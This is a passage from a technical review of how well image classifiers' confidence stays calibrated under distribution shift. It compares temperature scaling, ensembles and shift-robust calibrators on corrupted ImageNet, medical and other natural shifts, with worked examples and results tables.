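TransCal did much better in a separate test on the same reviews, where Moreo averaged its corrected probabilities to estimate the share of positive reviews. It beat every other method, including those designed for that task. Moreo suggests that TransCal's probabilities are right on average but less reliable within individual bins. Similarly, a weighted temperature gives the correct average of 70% across types A and B but the wrong confidence for both types.

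## Experiments on how shift changes confidence

Weighting a temperature towards a new population requires data from that population. Many operators have none, so they fit a temperature once on source data and keep using it. Whether this helps depends on how confidence changes relative to accuracy as inputs become less familiar.

Researchers can measure how shift changes confidence by degrading labelled test images by increasing amounts. ImageNet-C, for example, contains ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur, snow, JPEG compression and other corruptions, each at five levels of severity.

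### Growing overconfidence

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, corrupted test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, each at five severities. They also tested a network that predicts clicks on online adverts, replacing a growing share of its categorical inputs with random values. The table shows the median and upper quartile of ECE across the altered datasets. The ensemble averages the probabilities of ten separately trained networks.

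| Altered data | No correction | Temperature from source labels | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Adverts, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Adverts, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

On images, the temperature fitted on source data reduced the calibration error, but much of it remained when the shift was severe. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that good calibration on source data does not guarantee good calibration under shift. Ensembles did better on images, and five networks gave most of the benefit, but an operator with one frozen network cannot build an ensemble.

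On the advert data, the source temperature made calibration worse than no correction and raised the Brier score. A temperature below 1 would explain this. The advert network went through its training data only once, so it had less chance to develop the overconfidence that Guo and colleagues traced to long training. This explanation is a guess, but the same kind of harm appeared in later experiments on images.

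### Newer architectures

For images, Ovadia and colleagues tested convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture. By 2021 there were strong alternatives, such as the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 networks from 16 families on ImageNet and 78 shifted versions of it. ViT and another non-convolutional family, MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Their calibration error grew with corruption, but more slowly than that of other families.

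Larger networks tended to be worse calibrated on ImageNet itself, but in most families they tended to be better calibrated under strong corruption. The amount of pretraining (earlier training on a larger, more general collection) made little difference to calibration. After temperature scaling, one convolutional network had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. Minderer and colleagues therefore suspected that architecture mattered more.

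Minderer and colleagues also found that the families with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet kept their lead on the shifted datasets. Ovadia and colleagues compared ways of estimating uncertainty with similar networks, rather than families of networks, so the two results can both be true even though they seem to contradict each other. A well-calibrated family can keep its lead even if fitting a temperature to any one of its members gives little protection under shift.

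Small differences in ECE between these results are hard to interpret because the chance error in ECE depends on accuracy. Minderer and colleagues sorted 40,000 images into 100 equally full bins. With that setup, a perfectly calibrated network would have a measured ECE of about 0.012 by chance if its confidence were near 0.9 on every image, and about 0.020 if it were near 0.5. A small rise in ECE under corruption could therefore come from the loss of accuracy alone.

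The exception was the EfficientNet-NoisyStudent family, which was underconfident on ImageNet and whose calibration error fell as corruption grew. It was the only family in the study that used label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities. With two classes and a smoothing of 0.1, for example, the training target for the true class is 0.95 instead of 1. A network that learned these targets perfectly would give a confidence of 0.95 even to images it always classified correctly.

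To test this explanation, Minderer and colleagues trained one architecture with several amounts of smoothing. Before correction, some smoothing gave the lowest calibration error, and the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. After they fitted a temperature on source data, the network without smoothing had the lowest error at every severity. They concluded that smoothing lowers confidence, which can happen to suit a particular amount of shift, but does not improve calibration in general.

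### Underconfident networks in 2025

The exception had become common by 2025. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested one version of each of six architectures. They classed ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer as older and ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA as newer. ResNet and ConvNeXt are convolutional, and the others are transformers. All three newer networks had been extensively pretrained, but so had ViT.

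The newer networks were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of images and had an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for ViT. Hekler and colleagues then tested the networks on 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet (19 corruptions at five severities). Accuracy fell for every network as severity increased. Calibration error rose for the older networks but fell for the newer ones.

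Two sets of natural photographs gave similar results. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 new photographs collected by nearly the same procedure as ImageNet. On these, ECE was 0.022 to 0.037 lower than on ImageNet for the newer networks and 0.016 to 0.051 higher for the older ones. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. On these, calibration became much worse for the older networks but hardly changed for the newer ones. The comparison was unfair to one of the older networks, which was itself a ResNet-50.

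Hekler and colleagues also fitted temperatures and three more flexible calibrators on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images. On the remaining images, temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. Under shift, the results depended on the network:

- For EVA, the same temperature raised ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 and by 0.034 at severity 5, compared with no correction. The other three calibrators also made it worse at both severities, and calibration did not help even on ImageNet-V2.
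- For ConvNeXt, the calibrators greatly reduced the error on ImageNet-V2 but increased it on ImageNet-A.
- For ResNet and ViT, they reduced the error on both natural sets, though by less on ImageNet-A.
- For Swin, they had little effect anywhere.

Even after a harmful correction, the newer networks had lower calibration error under severe shift than the older ones. Their confidence also rose less relative to accuracy as the images changed. Some of their advantage therefore seems real, although the falling ECE exaggerates it.

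### How a source temperature does harm

The same correction can help on the source and do harm under shift, as a two-class example shows. Suppose a network gives every source image a confidence of 0.80 and is right 88% of the time. The gap between its logits is $\ln(0.80/0.20) \approx 1.39$, but it should be $\ln(0.88/0.12) \approx 1.99$. The correction therefore multiplies the logits by about 1.44, a temperature of 0.70.

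After a severe shift, the network gives a confidence of 0.70 and is right 68% of the time. Its accuracy has fallen by 20 points but its confidence by only 10, so the original underconfidence has nearly disappeared. The logit gap is now 0.85. Multiplying it by 1.44 gives 1.22, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.77.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Error | Corrected confidence | Error after correction |
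|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 88% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Mild shift | 82% | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Severe shift | 68% | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 0.09 |

The network appears to become better calibrated as conditions get worse if it is left uncorrected. After correction, its calibration error grows from 0 to 0.09, which is the usual pattern for an older network. Correcting for the severe shift would take a multiplier of about 0.89, which lowers confidence, but the multiplier obtained from the source data raises it.

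The correction can make calibration worse even when the network is underconfident. At a confidence of 0.70, it adds about 7 points, so it brings confidence closer to accuracy only if accuracy is above 73.6%, halfway between the original and corrected confidence. If accuracy were 72%, the network would be underconfident by 2 points before the correction and overconfident by about 5 after it. This could explain why the correction harmed ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-A, where the network was still underconfident.

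For an overconfident network, by contrast, the correction is usually too weak. Suppose the network gives a confidence of 0.90 on the source and is right 80% of the time, so its temperature is 1.58. If a shift lowers its confidence to 0.85 and its accuracy to 60%, the correction reduces confidence to 0.75 and the error from 25 points to 15. In the image experiments of Ovadia and colleagues, the source temperature likewise helped but left a large error.

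An operator can therefore get some warning from the fitted temperature. If it is below 1, the correction will raise every confidence, even after a shift that has already made the network overconfident. Forbidding temperatures below 1 would prevent this harm, but it would also leave underconfidence on the source data uncorrected. For ConvNeXt, that underconfidence amounted to an ECE of 0.094.

Architecture is a less reliable guide. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling helped their ViT-B/16 on both natural shifts. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) reports that temperature scaling often worsened a ViT-B/16's calibration on corrupted ImageNet photographs, including those with snow, changed brightness or JPEG compression. Networks with the same architecture can be trained differently, which can affect whether they start out overconfident or underconfident.

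### Different results on medical images

Hekler and colleagues next adapted ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT to four medical tasks: classifying breast ultrasound images, chest X-rays of children, photographs of skin lesions and scans of the retina. They started from networks trained on ImageNet and continued training on each task's images, which numbered from 780 to more than 109,000.

ConvNeXt had been more accurate than ViT on ImageNet but worse calibrated. On all four medical tasks, however, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. Calibrators helped about as much on skin lesions as they had on ImageNet, but less on the other three tasks. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable, although more flexible methods had done better on ImageNet.

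Hekler and colleagues applied 15 corruptions to the skin images, some of them imitating clinical problems such as black corners. Calibration error rose with classification error for all four architectures, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, which had previously become better calibrated as images got worse. ConvNeXt still had the lowest calibration error and the highest accuracy.

The same architectures behaved differently after different training, so architecture alone cannot explain the ImageNet results. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) provide further evidence in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*. They trained a smaller ConvNeXt from scratch to sort ImageNet pictures into 25 broad categories. The model was overconfident on familiar kinds of object, with an average confidence of 95.4% and an accuracy of 91.3%.

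Hekler and colleagues think extensive pretraining on similar images made the newer networks robust on ImageNet. Their experiments did not separate pretraining from other training choices, such as data augmentation and regularisation, and the label smoothing experiment shows that a training choice can produce the same pattern. They recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling for deployment, but their ImageNet-A results show that temperature scaling can do harm when the shift is severe. Their choice of network is therefore better supported than their use of temperature scaling.

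### Calibrators compared without shift

All four calibrators, including the more flexible ones, harmed EVA at high severity. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of calibrators on data without deliberate shift, with nearly 2,000 experiments on image and tabular data. It ranks calibrators by how much they reduce the Brier score. A calibrator uses only the classifier's output, so it cannot improve the classifier's ability to separate the classes, and any reduction in the Brier score must come from better calibration.

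The table shows average reductions, multiplied by 100, for 20 image experiments with up to 200 classes and for eight networks on ImageNet. Negative numbers mean the calibrator made the score worse. "Per class" means a separate calibrator handles each class, and the probabilities are then rescaled to sum to 1.

| Calibrator | Brier, 20 experiments | ECE, 20 experiments | Brier, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet |
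|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured matrix scaling | 5.17 | 8.87 | too slow | too slow |
| Structured vector scaling | 4.80 | 8.84 | 0.33 | 3.21 |
| Platt scaling, per class | 4.52 | 8.21 | 0.11 | 2.89 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.09 | 8.58 | 0.32 | 3.20 |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 4.06 | 8.58 | 0.42 | 3.84 |
| Histogram with equally full bins, per class | −5.10 | 6.69 | −65.06 | 2.84 |
| Matrix scaling | −10.12 | −4.21 | too slow | too slow |

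Structured matrix scaling has as many parameters as ordinary matrix scaling, but it penalises large parameter values more strongly when there are many classes and few labels. This penalty moved matrix scaling from last place to first on the 20 image experiments. Ensemble temperature scaling mixes the original probabilities, the temperature-scaled probabilities and equal probabilities for all classes.

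The histogram result on ImageNet shows why ECE was a poor basis for the ranking. ECE improved by 2.84 points while accuracy fell by 74 points. The method sorted each class's probabilities into ten bins, each holding a tenth of the images, and replaced each probability with the fraction of images in its bin that belonged to the class. Each of the 1,000 classes had only about a thousandth of the images, so even if they all fell into the class's top bin, they would make up about 1% of it. A typical image would be in the top bin for roughly 100 classes, and these could tie for the highest probability.

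For two-class tasks, the best methods fitted smooth curves with two or three parameters, including Platt scaling applied to log-odds. Models for tabular data often needed little correction. With recent models and more than two classes, the best calibrator reduced the Brier score by only 0.0003.

On ImageNet, the best calibrator reduced ECE by 0.6 percentage points more than plain temperature scaling, averaged over eight networks. At severity 5, temperature scaling raised the ECE of one network, EVA, by 3.4 points. Although this compares an average with a single network, the difference suggests that choosing a slightly better calibrator matters less than knowing whether a correction fitted on source data still applies. Berta and colleagues did not test their rankings under shift.

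### Corrupted images and real change

In corruption experiments, any change in calibration must come from the corruption, because the same labelled photographs appear with and without it. Researchers can also increase the severity gradually to find the point at which a correction starts to do harm. These experiments provide good evidence that a temperature fitted on source data can fail, and of how it fails.

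Results on the 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet are weaker evidence of how often shift changes confidence in practice. The versions all show the same scenes, so they are not 95 independent tests. Class frequencies stay the same across them, whereas at a new hospital they may change along with the cameras. No severity level corresponds to a typical clinic, and an average over 19 corruptions is a poor guide to the effect of any one fault.

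Corruption also degrades how images look, and networks react to this. Su and colleagues compared corruption with a less visible change, using clear images of unfamiliar kinds of object within familiar categories. On the 25 broad ImageNet categories, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91.0% on familiar kinds to 60.7% on new ones, while its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%.

They then corrupted pictures of the familiar kinds just enough to cause the same 30-point loss of accuracy. Corruption lowered confidence by 18.6 points, compared with 10.8 points for the new kinds, so corruption added about 12 points of overconfidence and the new kinds about 19. The new kinds added more overconfidence on all four datasets they compared. A safety margin based on corrupted images could therefore be too small for a clinic that sees a new variant of a known disease. Temperature and vector scaling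 fitted on familiar kinds reduced the calibration gap between familiar and new kinds but did not close it.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite image classifiers under cloud, a more realistic form of image degradation, using temperatures fitted on clean data. The temperatures improved calibration on clean images, but at the third level of cloud they raised average ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for networks pretrained on satellite data and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose networks.

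Testing on data from another source avoids having to simulate the shift. *Where Are We with Calibration Under Dataset Shift in Image Classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compares calibration methods under natural shifts. In a smaller study, *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two convolutional networks to detect a collapsed lung and fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays from one hospital system, then tested them on X-rays from another. The four temperatures fitted on source data were between 0.75 and 0.82.

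| Network and condition | ECE at the new hospital, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, collapsed lung | 0.022 to 0.028 | 0.049 to 0.050 |
| ResNet-50, fluid | 0.181 to 0.181 | 0.182 to 0.187 |
| DenseNet-121, collapsed lung | 0.049 to 0.046 | 0.057 to 0.057 |
| DenseNet-121, fluid | 0.100 to 0.105 | 0.159 to 0.162 |

The correction did not help consistently, and the changes were small. Zhang, Lam and colleagues stress that confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four cases, by 3 to 4 points. But any temperature below 1 raises confidence on wrong predictions, even when it improves calibration, so the rise is not separate evidence of harm. They fitted the temperatures on only 202 source images, so part of the underconfidence that the temperatures were meant to correct may be due to chance.

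## Experiments on calibrators designed to withstand shift

A temperature fitted on clean source images often fails under shift, partly because those images contain no examples of the shift. Since 2021, researchers have proposed calibrators that need no target labels and are meant to handle populations the developer has never seen. Some methods fit the calibrator beforehand on harder or more unusual images. Others adjust the temperature during use, based on a signal such as an input's distance from the training data.

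### Fitting on perturbed images

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2021), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, add noise to the labelled source images before fitting:

1. Choose ten strengths of Gaussian noise (random changes to every pixel), so that the classifier's accuracy falls in equal steps from its normal level to chance.
2. Pick one strength at random for each source image and add that much noise.
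3. Run the network on the noisy images and fit any calibrator to the resulting logits and the original labels.

The noise is meant to represent shift in general, on the argument that real shifts combine many small changes whose sum should be roughly Gaussian. That is hard to believe of a new viewpoint or a new variant of a disease, so support for the method has to come from its results.

A single temperature for both clean and noisy images has to be a compromise. Suppose noise causes the shift in the earlier example of an overconfident two-class network, where confidence fell from 0.90 to 0.85 and accuracy from 80% to 60%. The source temperature of 1.58 left confidence 15 points too high after the shift. Fitting on equal numbers of clean and noisy images gives a temperature of about 2.2, which leaves confidence 7 points too low on clean images and 9 points too high on noisy ones.

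Isotonic regression can avoid this compromise. It fits a rising step function from predicted probabilities to observed frequencies, so it could map 0.90 to 0.80 and 0.85 to 0.60. This works only because the network's confidence differs between the two kinds of image.

Tomani, Gruber and colleagues tested four networks on rotated, sheared and otherwise distorted CIFAR-10 images, and seven on corrupted ImageNet photographs. The table shows the ECE for five of these networks, averaged over all types and strengths of distortion.

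| Network | No correction | Temperature, clean images | Temperature, noisy images | Isotonic, clean images | Isotonic, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 0.323 | 0.158 | 0.053 | 0.176 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet121, CIFAR-10 | 0.206 | 0.151 | 0.135 | 0.168 | 0.088 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.130 | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.142 | 0.037 |
| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.057 | 0.045 | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.029 |
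| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.181 | 0.046 |

Fitting on noisy images improved isotonic regression for all 11 networks, but temperature scaling for only nine. For VGG19 on ImageNet, the temperature fitted on noisy images was worse than no correction. The method also reduced ECE for every calibrator on ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, although only one network was tested on it.

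On clean ImageNet images, the network had about as much calibration error with the temperature fitted on noisy images as with no correction. Isotonic regression stayed calibrated on the clean images. It can change predictions, but it hardly changed accuracy on ImageNet.

### Distance from the training data

Density-aware calibration gives each input its own temperature. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, start from the idea that a network is less reliable on inputs unlike anything it saw in training. For an input $x$, they divide the logits by

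$$S(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l} w_l\, s_l(x)$$

where $s_l(x)$ measures how far $x$ lies from the training data at layer $l$ of the network. To compute it, the operator takes the features of $x$ at that layer, scales them to a standard length, and finds the distance to the $k$-th nearest training example. For CIFAR-10, $k$ is 50. For ImageNet it is 10, with only 1% of the training images stored.

The weights $w_l$ cannot be negative, so a greater distance never raises confidence. Engineers fit them by minimising the squared error of the probabilities on labelled source images, then pass the rescaled logits to an ordinary calibrator such as temperature scaling.

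Suppose there is one layer, with $w_0 = 0.5$ and $w_1 = 2$. Two inputs both have a confidence of 0.90, but one lies at distance 0.4 from the training data and the other at distance 0.9. Their temperatures are 1.3 and 2.3, so their confidences become 0.84 and 0.72. If the two inputs had identical logits, a calibrator that used only the logits would give them the same confidence.

The method needs no shifted examples, but it has to extrapolate. It fits a straight line to how reliability falls with distance among source images, and assumes that the line still holds at distances no source image reached.

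On ImageNet and its corrupted versions, adding density-aware calibration to temperature scaling reduced the average ECE of a ResNet-152 from 4.5% to 3.5%. For BiT-M, a convolutional network pretrained on a larger dataset, average ECE fell from 7.2% to 4.4%. For a Vision Transformer, a source temperature raised ECE from 3.8% to 4.2%, and adding density-aware calibration only reversed that increase. The method usually improved more flexible calibrators too, but with one, ECE on CIFAR-100 rose from 11.0% to 15.0%. On clean images, density-aware calibration worsened calibration little or not at all.

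The most useful distances came from hidden layers, never from the logits. A hospital that records only logits therefore cannot use the method. A hospital with access to the hidden layers still needs the developer to supply features from the training patients. Tomani, Waseda and colleagues also note that choosing the layers can be difficult for very large networks.

*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) applies this idea to 3D object detection, replacing the stored training examples with a learned model of their density. It uses that density to adjust the temperature, both parameters of Platt scaling, or the input to isotonic regression.

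### Mixing an easy and a hard calibrator

The adaptive calibrator ensemble does not use hidden features. In *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*, Zou, Deng and Zheng (2023) argue that calibrators trained on source data fail on target data because the classifier gets a larger share of the target examples wrong. They define a dataset's difficulty as the ratio of incorrect to correct predictions.

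Their procedure first makes a difficult dataset out of ordinary source data, by keeping every wrong prediction and discarding most of the right ones until the classifier is wrong ten times as often as it is right. From 25,000 ImageNet images, this left 5,885. It then fits one calibrator to all the source data and another to the difficult set, and mixes their outputs. For temperature scaling, the result is

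$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\alpha}{T_{\text{easy}}} + \frac{1-\alpha}{T_{\text{hard}}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average confidence on the target}}{\text{average confidence on the source}}$$

If the two temperatures are 1.25 and 5, and average confidence falls from 0.85 on the source to 0.68 on the target, $\alpha$ is 0.8 and the mixed temperature is 1.47. The operator needs only a batch of unlabelled logits from the target to calculate $\alpha$.

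The method can respond to a shift only if the shift changes average confidence, so, like Salvador and colleagues' method, it would make no correction for the photographs of types A and B.

Zou and colleagues compared their method with fitting the calibrator on noisy images, testing both on six natural shifts from ImageNet. The base calibrator was a spline, a smooth curve that maps confidence to accuracy. The table shows ECE in percent for a ResNet-152 on five of the six shifts.

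| Test images | No correction | Spline, source | Mixed splines | Spline, noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2, matched to ImageNet | 9.5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| ImageNet-V2, easiest images | 4.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 9.3 |
| Sketches | 24.6 | 19.6 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Artistic renditions | 17.9 | 13.1 | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.9 | 45.4 | 31.1 | 32.4 |

Fitting the spline on noisy images prepared it for a severe shift, whether or not one occurred, so it helped greatly on sketches and renditions but did more harm than good on the mild shifts. Mixing adapted better to the size of the shift, and it kept calibration on ordinary ImageNet photographs close to that of the source spline. Across three networks and six shifts, mixing reduced the spline's error in 16 of 18 cases, and fitting on noisy images reduced it in 10.

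Mixing still left an error of 31% on ImageNet-A. Zou and colleagues compared many values of $\alpha$ on labelled test data and found that their formula came close to the best value for ImageNet-V2 but was less accurate for sketches and ImageNet-A. An operator would have no labels for this check.

### A temperature from the energy of the logits

Kim and Kwon (2024), in *Uncertainty Calibration with Energy Based Instance-wise Scaling in the Wild Dataset*, set a temperature for each input from its energy:

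$$F(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Energy reflects the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. It is −2.41 for logits of (2, 1, 0) and −12.41 for logits of (12, 11, 10). Networks tend to produce lower energies for familiar inputs, so researchers also use energy to detect unfamiliar ones.

The method fits one bell curve to the energies of correctly classified inputs, $P_{\text{right}}$, and another to those of misclassified inputs, $P_{\text{wrong}}$. Each input's temperature is then

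$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_{\text{right}}(F(x)) + \theta_2 P_{\text{wrong}}(F(x))$$

where $T_0$ is the ordinary source temperature. An energy typical of right predictions lowers the temperature, and one typical of mistakes raises it. To fit $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, engineers minimise squared error on labelled source images plus some unrelated images, such as house numbers for a classifier of animals and vehicles. Because the unrelated images belong to none of the classes, every prediction on them counts as a mistake.

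In the formula, both bell curves are close to zero when the energy is far outside the usual range. The temperature then returns to $T_0$, so an extremely unusual input gets the same correction as it would without the method.

An operator needs the raw logits for calibration that uses energy, because the energy of log probabilities is always zero. But for temperature, vector and matrix scaling, Berta and colleagues found that log probabilities were never significantly worse than logits.

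Kim and Kwon compared their method with calibrators fitted without unrelated images. Their supplement also reports results for energy-based scaling fitted without such images. The table shows ECE in percent, averaged over clean images and five levels of corruption.

| Network | No correction | Source temperature | Energy, source images only | Energy, with unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201, CIFAR-10 | 12.90 | 9.30 | 5.44 | 4.47 |
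| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 32.49 | 12.54 | 10.45 | 7.35 |
| DenseNet201, ImageNet | 6.99 | 5.49 | 5.49 | 4.92 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 7.32 | 5.57 | 5.57 | 5.31 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, energy helped even without unrelated images. On ImageNet, energy without them gave the same error as plain temperature scaling, so the whole improvement depended on the unrelated images. The full method did better still on natural shifts. On ImageNet sketches, the DenseNet's ECE was 17.1%, compared with 25.6% with a source temperature, but this comparison did not separate the effect of energy from that of the unrelated images.

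*Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling*, presented at a 2026 conference, introduces SMART, which sets each input's temperature using a different feature of the logits, the margin between the two largest. The paper proves that the margin narrows the range of temperatures that can produce a given confidence. For example, with ten classes, a margin of 2 and a desired confidence of 0.8, the temperature must lie between 0.56 and 1.44. The paper reports better calibration than earlier methods under several shifts, with as few as 50 labelled source examples. However, the proof starts from a desired confidence and does not determine what that confidence should be for an input from a new population.

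The methods differ in what an operator must have:

| Method | Needed for fitting | Needed in use |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | Labelled source images, access to the network | Logits |
| Density-aware calibration | Labelled source images, features of training data | Logits and hidden features |
| Adaptive calibrator ensemble | Labelled source logits | Logits of a target batch |
| Energy-based scaling | Labelled source logits, logits of unrelated images | Raw logits |
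| SMART | Labelled source logits | Logits |

### A test on eight natural shifts

By 2024, most of the evidence for these methods came from their inventors and from tests on artificially corrupted data. Roschewitz and colleagues tested several of them on shifts caused by real changes in place, equipment or population.

| Task | Classes | Source | Shifted data | Class frequencies change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
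| Living17, animals | 17 | Some kinds in each class | Other kinds | No |
| Entity30, broad categories | 30 | Some kinds in each class | Other kinds | No |
| Tissue slides | 2 | Three hospitals | Two other hospitals | No |
| Breast density | 4 | One scanner | Five other scanners, one other image type | No |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | CheXpert collection | MIMIC-CXR collection | Yes |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 5 | EyePACS collection | French and Indian collections | Yes |
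| Wildlife cameras | 182 | Some locations | Other locations | Yes |
| DomainNet, objects | 345 | Photographs | Drawings, paintings and other styles | Yes |

They trained networks with the standard loss and with four alternatives meant to improve calibration: label smoothing, entropy regularisation (which rewards uncertain predictions), a combination of the two, and focal loss (which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well). For each task and training method, they trained six architectures from scratch and adapted four pretrained networks, or five for each of the four medical tasks. This produced 420 networks, 240 trained from scratch and 180 adapted.

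They combined these networks with ten post-hoc calibrators, including temperature scaling, two forms of isotonic regression and energy-based scaling. They also tried adding density-aware calibration but did not test noisy images or the adaptive calibrator ensemble.

The design corrected the unfair comparison in the earlier work. Roschewitz and colleagues gave ordinary calibrators the same unrelated images that energy-based scaling received, and also tested energy-based scaling without them. For temperature scaling, the procedure is short:

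1. Take photographs of textures, numbering about 10% of the labelled source images, and run the network on them.
2. Give each texture an equal probability of $1/K$ for every one of the $K$ classes as its label.
3. Combine the textures with the source images and fit one temperature by minimising log loss.

Calibrators that used the textures gave the best calibration under shift on all eight tasks, by both ECE and Brier score, regardless of training method. Plain temperature scaling with textures gave the most consistent results and was at least as good as energy-based scaling. The calibrators did not differ significantly once they all used the textures. For the pretrained networks, temperature scaling with textures had the best average of source and target calibration on six of the eight tasks.

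The statistical tests treated each combination of architecture and task as a separate case. Networks trained on the same images are likely to share weaknesses, so they provide less evidence than 420 independent networks would. The 10% figure came from comparing different amounts on the same tasks. It was a good compromise for most of them, but the best amount varied between tasks and could differ again at a new hospital.

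Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on the source, as happened on Living17, Entity30, tissue slides, chest X-rays and retinopathy. Using textures could therefore worsen calibration at a hospital whose patients closely resemble the source population.

### Training methods and pretraining

No alternative training method consistently beat the standard loss after calibration. Before calibration, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks when the networks were trained from scratch. On Living17 and Entity30, its ECE was half that of standard training. This combination would suit a developer who wanted to release a network without a calibrator, but an operator with a frozen network cannot use it.

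In newer work, temperature scaling also removes most of the differences in ECE between training methods, at least on source data. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) compares several methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their ECE ranged from 2.2% to 6.3% before temperature scaling and from 0.5% to 1.1% after it. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) proposes another way of training for shift. For a ResNet-50 on clean CIFAR-10 images, temperature scaling reduced the method's advantage in ECE over standard training from 3.5 percentage points to 0.5.

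The results are less clear-cut for log loss. Even after temperature scaling, the training method in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* had about 6% lower log loss than the best competing method on both CIFAR datasets. Better training may help a network separate the classes, which temperature scaling cannot do.

Pretraining made a larger difference than the choice of loss. The adapted networks were substantially better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and calibrators with textures improved them further. To check whether size explained the difference, Roschewitz and colleagues compared a ViT-Base with and without pretraining. The pretrained version was better calibrated, and larger networks trained from scratch tended to be worse. This supports Hekler and colleagues' suspicion that pretraining helped their newer networks, although the tasks and networks differed.

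### Why photographs of textures might help

Textures have no obvious connection to mammograms or chest X-rays. Roschewitz and colleagues plotted the hidden features of source images, shifted images and textures for each task. The textures lay close to the other images on some tasks and far from them on others, but they improved calibration in both cases. This suggests that textures can help without resembling the target images.

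Kim and Kwon suggest that seeing images far from the training data makes a calibrator more robust, but they don't explain how. In temperature scaling, log loss on images labelled with equal probability for every class is lowest when the predicted probabilities are also equal, which requires an infinite temperature. Adding such images can therefore only raise the fitted temperature, which lowers confidence on every input.

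The two-class network from earlier shows the size of the effect. Suppose it gives 1,000 source images a confidence of 0.90 and is right on 80% of them, and also gives 100 textures a confidence of 0.90. Log loss is lowest when confidence equals the average label of the predicted class:

$$\frac{1000 \times 0.8 + 100 \times 0.5}{1100} \approx 0.77$$

The temperature rises from 1.58 to about 1.80, which makes confidence on source images 3 points too low. On shifted images with a confidence of 0.85 before scaling and an accuracy of 60%, the scaled confidence falls from 0.75 to 0.72, so overconfidence shrinks from 15 points to 12. The effect can be larger with more classes, because the label $1/K$ is smaller.

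This would explain why the textures worsen calibration on source data. It also implies that they should do harm under any shift that leaves a network underconfident after ordinary temperature scaling. But it does not show that the textures are needed, since an engineer could raise the temperature without them. They may still help by setting the size of the increase, which is larger for a network that is very confident about images it has no basis for classifying. The comparison did not include a fixed temperature increase, so this advantage remains a conjecture.

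### Ensembles

The advice for ensembles was the opposite. Roschewitz and colleagues built each ensemble by averaging the probabilities of three randomly chosen networks. These ensembles were better calibrated under shift than single networks, whichever calibrator they used. But using textures often made an ensemble's calibration worse under shift, especially on retinopathy, breast density and tissue slides, and did more harm on source data.

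Averaging alone lowers confidence when networks disagree. If two networks give class A a probability of 0.9 and a third gives it 0.1, the ensemble predicts A with a probability of 0.63, although each network was 90% sure of its own prediction. An ensemble's confidence cannot exceed the average confidence of its members, but its accuracy is often higher than theirs. If textures have also made the members less confident, the ensemble may become underconfident. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not test it directly.

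Fitting an ordinary source temperature to each network before averaging worked best for ensembles under shift. Fitting one temperature after averaging gave better calibration on source data but worse under shift. In *Beyond Accuracy*, ensembles reduced the calibration error on satellite images under cloud, but much of it remained.

### Corruptions and natural shifts compared

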